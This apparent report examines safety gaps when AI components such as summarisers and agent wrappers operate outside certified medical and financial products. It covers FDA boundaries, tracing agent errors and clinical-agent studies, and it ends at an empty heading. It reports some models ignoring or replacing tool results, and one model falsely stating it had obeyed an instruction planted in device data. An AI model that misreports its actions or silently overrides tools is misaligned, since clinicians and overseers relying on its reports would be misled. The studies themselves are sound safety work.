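# Safety gaps when an AI component sits just outside a regulated product's boundary

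## What certification covers and what can sit outside it

Medical devices, cars and financial firms must each pass a legal check before they can serve the public. A growing amount of AI software works with them without having passed the check itself. This software may summarise what a medical device has recorded, steer a car that was built without it, or place orders with a broker on a customer's behalf. The legal boundary around the checked product or firm determines whether anyone must test the software and who must act when it goes wrong.

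In *Building an AI-Enabled Cardiac Care Pathway* (2026), Hodson relays a scenario from Jon Kamerman, a manager at the medical technology company Philips. An algorithm cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds signs that a patient's heart is pumping weakly in an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. By the time the patient sees a cardiologist, there may also be an ultrasound, a stress test, a CT scan and a recording from a Holter monitor, a portable ECG recorder worn for a day or more. Kamerman proposes an AI "consolidator" that turns these results into a narrative. FDA's clearance of the ECG algorithm doesn't show that anyone has checked the narrative. If the narrative omitted the algorithm's finding or presented it as a settled diagnosis, the clearance would not protect the patient from either error.

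Whether ECG software counts as a medical device can depend on the input it uses. Under FDA's guidance on software that advises clinicians, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program that analyses the ECG waveform itself is a medical device, but one that works from a doctor's written report of the same ECG may fall outside the definition if it also meets the rest of a four-part test in US law.

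### What the legal gates provide

This report uses *certified product* to mean any product or firm that has passed the legal checks its sector requires. An *outside component* is an AI component that works with a certified product but falls outside its certification.

Products and firms enter regulated markets in different ways. FDA clearance allows a maker to sell a medical device it has shown to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Under type approval, the usual system for cars in Europe, an authority approves a vehicle type after tests on a sample, and the maker then certifies that each car it builds matches the type. In the United States, car makers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no agency approves the vehicles before sale. Registration allows a US brokerage to do business and places it under a supervisor, who does not approve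 each piece of software the firm uses.

A certified product usually comes with evidence, gathered before sale, that it is safe enough to sell. The maker must report serious incidents and control later changes, because test results for one version of the software may not apply to the next. The law makes a specified party responsible for the product. An authority can have a dangerous product recalled or, if the certification covers a firm, suspend the firm's business.

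The amount of evidence varies, though. In *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (2026), Kim says that 96 per cent of FDA's 1,200 or more AI devices came through the clearance route, and argues that the route's whole purpose is to spare makers from safety and efficacy testing. That is too strong for some products, since many makers do submit performance data to show equivalence. Still, the figure is a reason not to assume that everything inside the boundary has been thoroughly tested.

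### Where the boundary falls

In medicine, the boundary often depends on the intended use, which is what the maker says a product is for. For example, an activity monitor that measures heart rate is not a medical device if nobody intends or markets it for a medical purpose.

FDA also divides single products by function. An app might both analyse an ECG and book the follow-up appointment. In *Multiple Function Device Products*, FDA explains that it reviews the device function and considers the "other functions" only for their effect on the one under review. FDA counts three kinds of other function: those that are not devices, those that are devices but need no review before sale, and those to which it has chosen not to apply the rules. The legal news site JD Supra notes that a maker who later changes one of these functions should assess whether the change could significantly affect the part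 that FDA reviewed.

Clearance can also cover only a component of a device. *FDA Clears ECG Arrhythmia Analysis Library* (Hodson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 FDA cleared a package of heart-rhythm software from Monebo Technologies that other manufacturers build into their own ECG devices. A consultant on the application called it "a cleared starting point". The clearance does not cover the rest of each device.

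Financial rules mostly apply to particular kinds of firms. A bank has a supervisor who can ask about its AI tools, but the start-up that built them may not have one. Some rules instead apply to an activity, such as giving paid investment advice, no matter who does it.

The last kind of boundary separates one version of the software from the next. FDA lets a maker describe certain updates in advance, in a predetermined change control plan, and then release them without a new review. *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* (Freyer, Mathias and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the European Union, a change that affects safety or the intended purpose sends the device back to a notified body. Notified bodies are the organisations that certify all but the lowest-risk devices. A company that runs an uncertified summariser on another company's language model may receive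 a new version of the model without either safeguard.

### Three positions for an outside component

An outside component may read a certified product's outputs, supply its inputs, or stand between the product and the user.

A test from January 2026 illustrates what can go wrong when AI software interprets a device's outputs. A Washington Post columnist connected ten years of Apple Watch data to ChatGPT Health, an OpenAI service that answers questions about a user's own health records, and asked it to grade his heart. It gave him an F, he reports in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026). His doctor disagreed and put his risk of a heart attack very low. The grade relied on VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise, which the watch only estimates; independent researchers have found the estimates to be 13 per cent too low on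 average. When he repeated the question, the grade varied between F and B, though OpenAI said it could not reproduce the variation. The test used one man's data and an early release, and the disputed readings were consumer fitness estimates, so it does not prove that AI summaries distort the output of cleared devices. The mechanism would be the same, however, if downstream software treated a cleared device's rough measurement as a firm one.

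Errors can also enter through a regulated product's inputs. Freyer and colleagues list AI devices for intensive care that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from values in the patient's electronic record. If a hospital uses a language model to fill in that record from doctors' notes, and the model copies a temperature wrongly, the sepsis tool will work exactly as its maker tested it but use the wrong temperature. Similarly, openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners add to a finished car, supplies inputs to the car's own controls when it sends them steering commands.

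EchoNext, an FDA-authorised AI model that looks for structural heart disease in ECGs, is an intermediate case. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence brings AI-powered heart disease detection to doctors* describes a plan to offer it through OpenEvidence, a clinical AI platform that nearly two-thirds of US physicians use. The doctor submits an ECG on the platform and receives the prediction there, according to NewYork-Presbyterian, the hospital whose researchers helped to develop the model. On a sample of 3,200 ECGs, EchoNext detected 77 per cent of structural heart problems and cardiologists detected 64 per cent. These figures are for the model itself, and they will hold on the platform if the ECG reaches the model intact and the prediction comes back unaltered. Somebody has to make sure of both. The benefit is that OpenEvidence is free to clinicians, and a small practice might otherwise wait years for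 such a tool.

An AI agent, a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling other software, can occupy the middle position with far more freedom. When users reach a certified tool through an agent, the agent is an *agent wrapper*. It may select the tool, prepare the data and rewrite the answer, which puts it in all three positions at once. Freyer and colleagues describe a hospital version, "orchestrating AI", that would collect data from bedside devices, start the appropriate decision-support tool, alert the team and write up the record. They found no such system with approval. Current rules also have no risk class for one, they found, because those rules apply to one device at a time.

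### Oversight gaps and deliberate exemptions

An *oversight gap* is a hazard for which nobody has a duty to test beforehand, control changes, report harm or fix the fault. The definition applies to each hazard separately because one component can pose several. For example, a hospital may have to protect the records that a summariser reads, while nobody has to check how often the summariser omits a diagnosis. Different people can hold the four duties, so anyone judging a case has to look for each one. The right to sue does not close a gap by itself, because damages come after the injury. Freyer and colleagues also expect the division of liability to become highly complex where several systems act together.

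Lawmakers and regulators leave some software uncertified on purpose. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts that in 2016 Congress removed certain software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device. One condition was that the clinician should be able to review the basis for the advice. Congress also let the health secretary return a function to regulation, after notice and public comment, on finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. FDA has a looser tool, enforcement discretion, which lets it choose not to apply rules that still cover a product. In both cases, someone has considered the risk and can reconsider it. An exemption becomes a gap when the product, or the way people use it, no longer fits the reasons for the exemption and no one else has taken on the duties.

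There is a good case for exemptions. Freyer and colleagues report that clinical validation under European device law often costs more than start-ups and university groups can pay. Regulators also have limited time. Kim counts 18 FDA approvals of AI devices in 2016 and 235 in 2024, and reviewing appointment reminders leaves less time for ventilator software. Delaying useful software also does harm. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of FDA's 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the agency had held back new tools by adding conditions with no basis in the statute. FDA replaced that guidance in January 2026.

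The reasons for an exemption may not hold in practice. A doctor's review is a safeguard only if the doctor carries it out. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* reports FDA's warning that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, can lead clinicians to rely too heavily on software, especially when time is short. FDA therefore keeps software for time-critical decisions under device rules. But doctors in ordinary clinics are short of time too, and one who must retrace five test results to check a summary gains little from it. Mistakes are also harder to spot outside the boundary, because a maker whose software is not a device does not have to send FDA device incident reports. Freyer and colleagues discuss wider enforcement discretion for low-risk AI, on the condition that regulators monitor the market closely enough to know that the products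 really are low-risk.

### Goodhart's boundary problem

Exemptions also affect what people choose to build. Writing about finance during the banking crisis, the economist Charles Goodhart argued in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008) that effective regulation penalises firms inside the boundary relative to those just outside it, so business moves out. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a Geneva Report that Goodhart co-wrote, describes how effective rules lower regulated firms' returns. Customers gradually move their money to substitutes, and the regulated firms open affiliates outside the boundary to share in the better returns, as banks did with off-balance-sheet investment vehicles before 2007. In a crisis, customers rush to move their money back to the protected side, and the firms outside have to sell assets at whatever price they can get.

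Britain had a similar problem in 1973, when property lending had moved largely to "fringe banks" outside the ordinary controls. When the property market collapsed, so did the fringe banks, and the Bank of England organised a rescue of the better ones. Parliament extended the boundary to all banks in 1979. Size limits cause a different problem, because firms cluster just below them. Goodhart and his co-authors reject the two simple solutions, regulating every institution alike or regulating none, and conclude that supervisors will always have a boundary problem to manage.

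The point about incentives also applies well to products. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* advises makers of wearables who want to stay outside device regulation to make only wellness claims and avoid features that could imply diagnosis. This is ordinary legal advice, and some of it leads to a safer product, but some changes only the wording. Products could also cluster just outside the regulatory boundary. FDA intends to leave alone certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, so a maker has a reason to choose the longer period.

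Other parts of the argument do not transfer to medical devices. A panic among depositors has no obvious counterpart in heart monitors. Goodhart and his co-authors are content to let small firms fail as long as the financial system survives, whereas a device regulator has to care about each patient. An AI summariser depends on the monitor for data and takes no business from it. Unregulated financial firms also depend on banks, for credit, but the Geneva Report is sceptical of policing that link because hedge funds could set up their own lender. Software makers would find it harder to replace a certified sensor. Goodhart's theory gives a motive for building just outside a boundary, but his evidence comes from banks, so it does not show how many software makers act on that motive.

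### Safe parts in an unsafe whole

Two products that are each sound can still be dangerous together, even if no one builds outside a boundary to escape the rules. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson writes, "Safety is a system property, not a component property", and gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. When the lander extended its legs during descent, the movement produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The onboard software treated the signals as a landing, as programmed, and shut down the engines, so the craft crashed. Both the legs and the software had met their requirements. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to one in which a part fails.

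The parts can be groups of people. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized after leaving Zeebrugge, killing 193 people. The harbour ramp could not reach the ship's upper car deck, so the crew had filled ballast tanks to lower the bow. To keep to the schedule, the first officer returned to the wheelhouse before anyone had closed the bow doors, and the captain could not see the doors from there. Water then ran freely across an open deck. Leveson argues that the people who designed the ship, planned the harbour and set the timetable each made reasonable decisions given what they knew, but did not know how their decisions would affect the others.

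The maker of a heart monitor might set it to flag every doubtful rhythm, expecting a technician to discard most of the flags. If a summariser counts the flags correctly and reports forty episodes of abnormal rhythm, it meets its own specification but gives the doctor a false picture. Retesting the monitor or checking the summariser's counting would not reveal the problem, so somebody has to test the two together.

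FDA's policy on multiple functions partly addresses this problem, since it covers how the unreviewed functions affect the reviewed one. But the policy relies on the maker's own application, and a maker cannot describe software that someone else will attach two years later. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* introduces System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which lets analysts search for unsafe interactions as early as the concept stage, before there is anything to test. The analyst needs to understand both sides of the boundary, though. In the example, the monitor's maker knows why the monitor flags so much, and the summariser's maker knows what the model does with a flag. Unless a hospital or a regulator brings them together, neither has enough information to do the analysis.

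## Tracing what an AI agent does to a certified tool's inputs and outputs

When an AI agent calls a certified tool, the agent's software can log the call, the values sent and the result returned. An investigator can then follow one patient's data from the medical record to the answer on the screen to find out whether a wrong answer came from the tool or from the agent.

### Following one case through the chain

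Suppose a doctor asks an agent whether a patient with an irregular heartbeat needs a blood thinner. The agent should call a stroke-risk calculator, enter the patient's age and medical history, read the score, consider it alongside the rest of the record and answer the doctor. It might also draft the prescription. Each step has its own typical error.

| Step | Typical error | Sign in the log |
|---|---|---|
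| Decide whether to call the tool | The agent answers from memory | No call in a case that needed one |
| Choose the tool | It picks a similar tool, or only one of the two it needs | A tool name that does not fit the question |
| Fill in the inputs | It enters a wrong value, unit or date, or guesses a missing one | Inputs that differ from the patient's record |
| Read the result | It ignores the result, or takes a failed search to mean "nothing found" | An error or empty response, then a confident answer |
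| Combine the result with other material | It overrules a correct result, or mixes data from different dates | An answer that changes for no stated reason |
| Present the answer | It drops a warning or turns an estimate into a fact | Final text that differs from the stored result |
| Act | It sends an order that the result does not support, or sends it twice | An action with no matching result or approval |

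The same steps apply outside medicine, for instance when a trading agent fills in a broker's order form.

An agent's failure to call the tool when it was needed is the hardest error to find, because it leaves nothing in the log. To find these failures, an investigator has to get a list of the patients who needed the tool from another source, such as the hospital's records.

Some wrong inputs also look normal. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), which classifies errors in medical calculation, separates copying errors, such as a value from the wrong date, from errors of clinical meaning. In one of its examples, a model treats "trace ascites", a little fluid in the abdomen, as "no ascites". The logged input is a valid entry, so a reviewer can find the mistake only by comparing it with the doctor's note. Agents that work with scans may also use the wrong series of images or accept a faulty outline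 of an organ, according to *Volumetric Radiology AI in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), and a faulty outline can change an estimate of volume or radiation dose.

Empty search results need particular care. Many hospitals exchange records through a data standard called FHIR, and *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) warns that one malformed search term can return no results and no error message. An agent that used such a term to search for earlier strokes might tell the calculator that the patient had none.

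The investigator can separate the tool's errors from the agent's by rerunning the case in parts. Running the tool on inputs that a clinician has checked shows whether the tool is wrong. If it gives the right result on those inputs but a wrong one on the agent's, the agent filled in the inputs incorrectly. If the stored result is right but the answer on the screen is wrong, the agent misread, overruled or reworded the result. This requires a log of the exact inputs, the raw result, the final text and the versions of the tool and the model.

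Tracing is easier when extracting the inputs and calling the tool are separate steps. In many medical agents, the model does both in a single loop, and *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) argues that this makes errors of clinical interpretation hard to tell from errors in the tool. The paper's system has the model fill in a fixed form, then runs the calculator as ordinary code, so a reviewer can inspect the form before the calculation.

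### What small errors add up to

The figures in this example are illustrative. A tool detects 95 per cent of patients who have a disease. The agent calls the tool in 98 per cent of the cases where it should, supplies correct inputs 97 per cent of the time and reports the result faithfully 96 per cent of the time. The share of patients whom the whole chain detects is

0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.96 ≈ 0.867, or about 86.7 per cent.

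Of 1,000 patients with the disease, the tool alone would find 950, while the tool and agent together would find about 867. The agent adds about 83 missed cases to the tool's 50, even though each of the agent's steps looks good by itself.

Multiplying the rates assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that a case that goes wrong at one step is no more or less likely than others to go wrong at the next. It also assumes that any error makes the patient's final result wrong, although a slightly wrong input will sometimes still produce the right result.

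Real errors tend to cluster, since a confusing record can cause errors in both the agent and the tool. The chain would detect 95 per cent of cases if all the errors fell on the same patients, and 86 per cent if no two fell on the same patient. Clustering improves the average, but the average can hide a group of patients for whom the system works badly. Suppose one patient in ten has a disorganised record. For these patients, the agent's inputs are right 79 per cent of the time and the tool detects 77 per cent of cases, compared with 99 and 97 per cent for everyone else. The averages are still 97 and 95 per cent, and the chain detects 87.0 per cent of cases overall, but only 57 per cent among patients with disorganised records.

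An investigator can avoid assuming that errors at different steps are independent by measuring each step only on cases that the earlier steps handled correctly. The resulting success rates can be multiplied even if errors cluster.

The calculation also changes if the agent catches some of the tool's mistakes, perhaps because a negative result doesn't fit the patient's symptoms. If the agent recovered 40 per cent of the patients the tool missed, the detection rate at the tool's step would rise from 95 to 97 per cent, and the rate for the whole chain would rise to 88.5 per cent. If it recovered all of them, the chain would reach only 91.3 per cent, because the agent would still make its own errors elsewhere. An agent that can overrule the tool will also sometimes do so when the tool is right. Some of those errors are false alarms, which a detection rate does not count, so the investigator needs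 a second calculation for patients who do not have the disease.

### Agents that call clinical calculators

Several groups measured parts of this chain in 2026. Most used research or simulated tools, so the results are evidence about how agents behave, not about any certified product. Clinical calculators, which turn a patient's details into a risk score or a dose, suit these tests because each case has a known answer.

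*MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 2,268 patient cases with 77 calculators. The paper's own agent design performed best when it used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When the question named the calculator, this agent scored 99.6 out of 100 for choosing the tool and got 80 per cent of the final results right. When the question stated only a clinical goal and the case needed several calculators, it scored 60 for tool choice and got just under 60 per cent of the final results right.

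The type of error also changed. When the question named one calculator, 929 of the 936 errors that Zhao and colleagues list were wrong values, units or categories in the inputs. When it needed several calculators and named none, 883 of 1,120 errors came from the agent overlooking a calculator, choosing the wrong one or adding an unnecessary one. A maker who tests an agent only on questions that name the tool will miss most of these selection errors. Accuracy was also lower for calculators with more inputs, falling from 69 per cent for those with up to three to 43 per cent for those with more than seven.

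Some calculators need another calculator's result as an input. Zhao and colleagues also tested 62 such cases with ReAct, a common agent design in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. ReAct with GPT-5-mini got 82 per cent of the inner calculations right but only 26 per cent of the final ones. Their own design checks each input for type, unit and agreement with the patient's notes before the calculator runs. Removing these checks lowered its final accuracy from 76 to 65 per cent.

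*MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 118 tasks through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside software and data. The models had to find the patient's data in a hospital-style database, decide which calculators applied and work out the results. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, chose 67 per cent of the required calculators and retrieved 71 per cent of the required data, but only 34 per cent of its calculations were correct. For GPT-5, 27 per cent were correct. It had a programming tool for the arithmetic but used it only about once in every 17 tasks.

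Zhu and colleagues supplied a database, web search and a programming tool, but no ready-made calculators, so the models had to remember each formula or look it up. An agent with a certified calculator would therefore not necessarily fail two times in three, as these low scores might suggest. All 23 models also date from 2025 or earlier. The reluctance to use tools does carry over to models that have a calculator. *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests for language models, found that a calculator improved some models and made others worse, and that strong models such as Gemini 3 Pro sometimes skipped the tool or replaced its result with their own. It sorts the failures by patterns that are easy to find in a log: no call, an ignored result, a malformed call, or five or more calls that still end in a wrong answer.

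The calculator can also be at fault. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) audited the 55 calculators in a well-known benchmark and found more than 20 errors, including wrong coefficients and typing mistakes that set part of a score to zero. Some of these errors had carried over into the benchmark's answer key, so an agent could lose marks for a correct answer. Zhao and colleagues built 46 of their calculators from the same benchmark's logic, which they describe as validated. Anyone who repeats their experiment should check that these errors have been fixed.

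### When the imaging tool is wrong

Researchers can separate the two kinds of error by making the tool wrong on purpose. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, asked four Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Each model first answered from the image alone. It could then call an image-analysis tool, which the researchers had set up to return the opposite of the truth. In a separate run, they presented the false finding as a sentence attributed to a radiologist. For each model, the table covers only the questions it first answered correctly.

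| Model | Questions | Gave up the right answer after a false tool result | Gave up the right answer after a false statement attributed to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 42.9% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 20.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 7.7% | 76.9% |

The individual percentages are rough because there were so few questions. The comparison between tool and radiologist is also imperfect, because the models had to request the tool's finding but were given the radiologist's without asking. Sonnet 5 looks more resistant than it was because it called the tool in only eight of its 15 cases, and it abandoned the right answer in three of those eight.

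Roy and colleagues tested models with both truthful and false tool results. Opus 5 kept its answer after a false result in 12 of 13 cases, but in 16 of 18 cases it gave the same answer whether the tool was right or wrong. It seems to have mostly disregarded the tool rather than recognised its errors. A hospital that put such an agent around a certified imaging product would get little protection from the product's accuracy, and could not detect this from a log of successful calls.

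The models' explanations were of little use as evidence, because a model that gave up a right answer almost never mentioned a conflict. In one case Opus 5 first described the diaphragm's curve as normal, then reported that the curve was gone after the radiologist's false statement. An investigator should therefore compare the answers before and after the result arrives, which requires the agent to record its first answer. Telling the models to verify the tool's findings against the image helped somewhat, and Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 83 to 50 per cent.

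In *ToolGate* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about ordinary images, a wrong tool result turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 43 of 309 cases (13.9 per cent). These rates depend heavily on the model and on how the false information reaches it, so one agent's rate is a poor guide to another's.

Agents can learn to catch a tool's mistakes. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, observed that different chest X-ray tools fail on different images. They trained an agent on cases with known answers, rewarding it for overruling the majority of the tools correctly and penalising it for overruling them wrongly. The trained agent was more accurate than the best single tool. Huai, Yang and Li (2026), in *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, trained an agent to judge which tool to believe for each type of question. Both methods need several tools that make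 different mistakes, so neither applies to an agent wrapped around a single certified product, which has no second tool for comparison.

### Agents that read device data

Sentinel, an agent built by the US remote-monitoring company AnsibleHealth, reads measurements from blood pressure cuffs, pulse oximeters and scales in patients' homes and decides how urgently someone should respond. It runs on Claude Opus 4.6 and can call 21 tools, most of which fetch parts of the patient's record. The company's own study, *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026), tested Sentinel on 500 past readings and compared its decisions with the majority view of three clinicians. Sentinel caught 23 of 24 emergencies and 92 of the 104 readings that needed a response within a day. Because the test included only 24 emergencies, the true detection rate for emergencies could be from about 79 per cent to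 nearly 100.

The majority view was also an imperfect standard. Two physicians later reviewed the 17 cases in which Sentinel had rated the urgency furthest above the majority view, and after discussion they agreed with Sentinel on all of them.

Kim and colleagues also published counts of the agent's tool calls. Sentinel fetched the patient's diagnoses, medications and earlier measurements every time, and retrieved clinical notes in 54 per cent of cases. Such counts can show that an agent skipped a source, but not whether it needed the source or understood what it read. The overall scores do not show which step went wrong for the 12 readings Sentinel missed. Step-by-step results are still uncommon. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical agents and found that researchers assess tool choice, reliable execution and recovery from errors less consistently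 than accuracy on the task.

One study of brain recordings examined a system that separates calculation from explanation. The company NeuraDock makes a headset with seven electrodes for electroencephalography (EEG). A fixed program on the user's computer does all the calculations, and a language model receives only a short summary of the results and explains them. In *What the LLM Should Not Say*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked two models, qwen3.7-max and kimi-k2.6, 36 questions about what the system could and could not do. Some were trap questions, for example about activity at the front of the head, where the headset has no electrodes and so cannot support claims.

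Each model answered every question with four different amounts of background information, which produced 288 answers. With only a general instruction about EEG, 26 per cent of the answers gave the right decision, included most of the required facts and made none of the listed false claims. With a description of the headset, the software and the limits of the science, 67 per cent did. The models also refused fewer of the requests that the system could handle, down from 28 to 8 per cent. The company wrote the questions, so an outside test might give lower figures.

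The calculating program also had a fault. When Xu and colleagues fed it artificial signals in which one electrode went dead for between one and 15 seconds, it never detected the failure. In another test, the program produced identical results each time it analysed the same recording. A fixed program is easier to test than a language model, but if it misses a type of signal problem, it will miss it in every run.

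### UpDoc: a fixed calculation behind a conversation

UpDoc, a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes that FDA cleared on 23 December 2025, also separates conversation from calculation. According to the clearance documents (FDA, 2025), a clinician first sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient then types, chats or speaks to report glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken. A connected glucose meter can also send readings. The app computes the next dose from the clinician's settings and, by default, changes a dose by no more than 20 per cent at a time. If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

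FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists a "Conversation Service" and a "Clinical Service" as separate parts of the software. Neither FDA document mentions a language model. The mention of one comes from the company, which announced in June 2026 that FDA had cleared what it called the first software medical device with patient-facing large language models, according to *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) by the law firm McGuireWoods. *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, by the law firm Steptoe, links the announcement to the December clearance and explains that the language model handles the conversation while a locked algorithm sets the dose.

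This design prevents the language model from inventing a dose, but it does not guarantee that the algorithm receives the right facts. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) describes this as the main remaining risk. For example, a patient might say, "I was 110 this morning, and 210 last night after dinner." If the software stores 210 as the morning reading, the algorithm may raise the insulin dose even though the patient's morning glucose is on target. The 20 per cent limit would hold a dose of 30 units to 36, but if the same mistake affected three increases in a row, the dose could reach about 52 units unless the clinician's maximum stopped it earlier. The lock has a similar weakness, because it works only if the symptom reaches the algorithm. A patient who mentions feeling "a bit shaky, but fine" may be logged as having no symptoms.

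The company tested the software, its security and its usability, but did no clinical testing. FDA accepted the evidence that patients and clinicians could operate the app safely. Neither document gives an error rate for readings that patients speak or type in conversation, so the public cannot tell how often UpDoc's input step gets a reading wrong.

FDA also approved a plan for later updates. Every update must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. Readings imported from a new source must match manual entries exactly. The plan covers new insulin products, new languages and new ways to enter data, but none of its categories mentions replacing the language model. For any change outside the plan, the company has to assess whether the change requires a new submission to FDA.

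UpDoc's conversation software is part of the certified product, so the maker's duties cover a misheard reading. If a patient instead connected a general-purpose agent to an ordinary dose calculator, oversight might not cover the same mistake.

### A gateway that cannot send commands

*A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (Gerlach and Fischer, University of Lübeck, 2026) describes a program that lets an agent read bedside devices without controlling them. The program, called a gateway, sits between the agent and the network through which monitors and ventilators share data. The agent can read measurements and alarms. It can also propose a change, such as more oxygen from a ventilator, and the gateway checks whether the proposal is within the permitted range and relies on recent data. The gateway then records the outcome, but it sends no command, even after a person approves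 the proposal.

The language model stays outside the trusted part of the system, so protection against unwanted commands does not depend on how the model behaves. The gateway will not start in any mode that would allow commands. In the tests, the counter for every attempt to operate a device stayed at zero. This result holds only if nobody has tampered with the gateway or its host computer.

The study follows one simulated measurement through the system. A monitor reports a heart rate of 148 beats per minute, above its alarm limit of 125. The gateway looks up the device's numerical code, adds the label "heart_rate" and passes on the unchanged value with the active alarm. If it doesn't recognise a code, it marks the measurement as unknown. It also marks readings that are invalid or out of date, and in one test it rejected a proposal that relied on data more than five seconds old. The audit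 file records the device's identity, the data, the prompt, the time and the reason for each decision, and it can reveal later alterations. However, someone could delete the most recent entries unnoticed unless a copy exists elsewhere.

Five language models answered questions about simulated devices and passed 414 of 420 tests. GPT-OSS 20B failed three times by writing that no alarm was active while setting the data field for an active alarm to "true". A program reading that field would have raised a false alarm, even though a doctor reading the sentence would have been correctly informed. GPT-4.1 mini failed the other three tests by reporting that it had obeyed an instruction planted in the data, when the rest of its answer showed it had not. An investigator should therefore check the written answer and the data fields against each other.

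The tests involved no physical devices or patients. An ordinary program without a language model also passed all 28 distinct tasks, so they were fairly easy, and the high score does not show how the models would handle a busy ward. Gerlach and Fischer acknowledge that a model could still produce a misleading summary. The gateway would stop that model from changing a ventilator's settings, but a nurse who believed the summary could still change them by hand.

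### A wrong judgement that passes every check

Both designs will carry out or pass on a clinician's mistake. If a doctor gives UpDoc a glucose target that is too low for a frail patient, the patient may receive too much insulin even if the conversation software records every reading correctly and the algorithm computes every dose correctly. UpDoc offers some protection, since it may tell a patient who reports low glucose to eat something sweet or contact the clinician, but those instructions also follow the clinician's plan. With the gateway, if someone had set the monitor's alarm limit to 160, a heart rate of 148 would trigger no alarm, and the agent would correctly report that there was none.

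In the chain calculation, each of these cases would count as a success at every step. The investigator has to start before the agent's first decision and ask whether the treatment plan or alarm limit suited the patient, so the log must also show who chose the setting and when. UpDoc keeps a dated history of changes to each treatment plan, so an investigator can at least see which settings were in effect when the app computed a dose.

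## Deciding whether clinical software is a medical device in the United States

Once an investigator has traced an error to an outside component, the next question is whether device law covers that component. In US law, a product is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The exemptions from this definition that Congress created for software in 2016 are in section 520(o) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Paragraph (1)(E) of that section deals with clinical decision support (CDS), software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. Such software is *non-device CDS* if the maker's intentions for it meet four criteria:

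1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a test on blood or another sample, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, and so not to rely primarily on them.

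FDA explains how it reads these criteria in guidance that binds neither the agency nor the public. It replaced its September 2022 guidance with a looser version on 6 January 2026, then reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The National Law Review had pointed out that one passage in the 6 January text still treated support for time-critical decisions as failing criterion 3, although FDA had deleted most such language. The reissue removed the leftover words. FDA lists the January 2026 guidance as final, so the 29 January text is the one to use when checking a product.

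### Signals and single measurements

Under Criterion 1, software that interprets raw measurements remains subject to the device rules. FDA reads "medical image" broadly, so an ordinary photograph counts as one if software analyzes it for skin cancer. A "pattern" is a series of repeated measurements, such as an ECG waveform or the readings from a continuous glucose monitor.

In 2022 FDA wrote that sampling frequency mattered and that single and continuous samples lay on a continuum. In 2026 it added that separate measurements, such as routine vital signs taken at clinic visits, generally do not form a pattern by themselves. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this more a clarification than a real change. FDA still does not say how many readings per day make separate measurements a pattern, but its examples narrow the range.

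| Data | What the software does | Is it a pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| Daily blood chemistry results | Suggests options for intravenous fluids | No |
| Daily heart rate and oxygen readings | Predicts hospital admission for heart failure | No, but the software is a device for other reasons |
| Hourly heart rate and oxygen readings | Warns that a patient is deteriorating | Yes |
| Glucose readings every 30 minutes from a continuous monitor | Warns of low glucose | Yes |
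| Repeated troponin tests over 24 hours | Estimates the size of a heart attack | Yes |
| Five successive intervals between heartbeats | Flags a possible irregular rhythm | Yes |

For heart rate and oxygen, the line between device and non-device software seems to fall somewhere between daily and hourly readings, so the status of software that reads these vital signs every six hours is unclear. Frequency alone does not settle every case, because a hospital may test troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, only a few times a day.

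### Medical information

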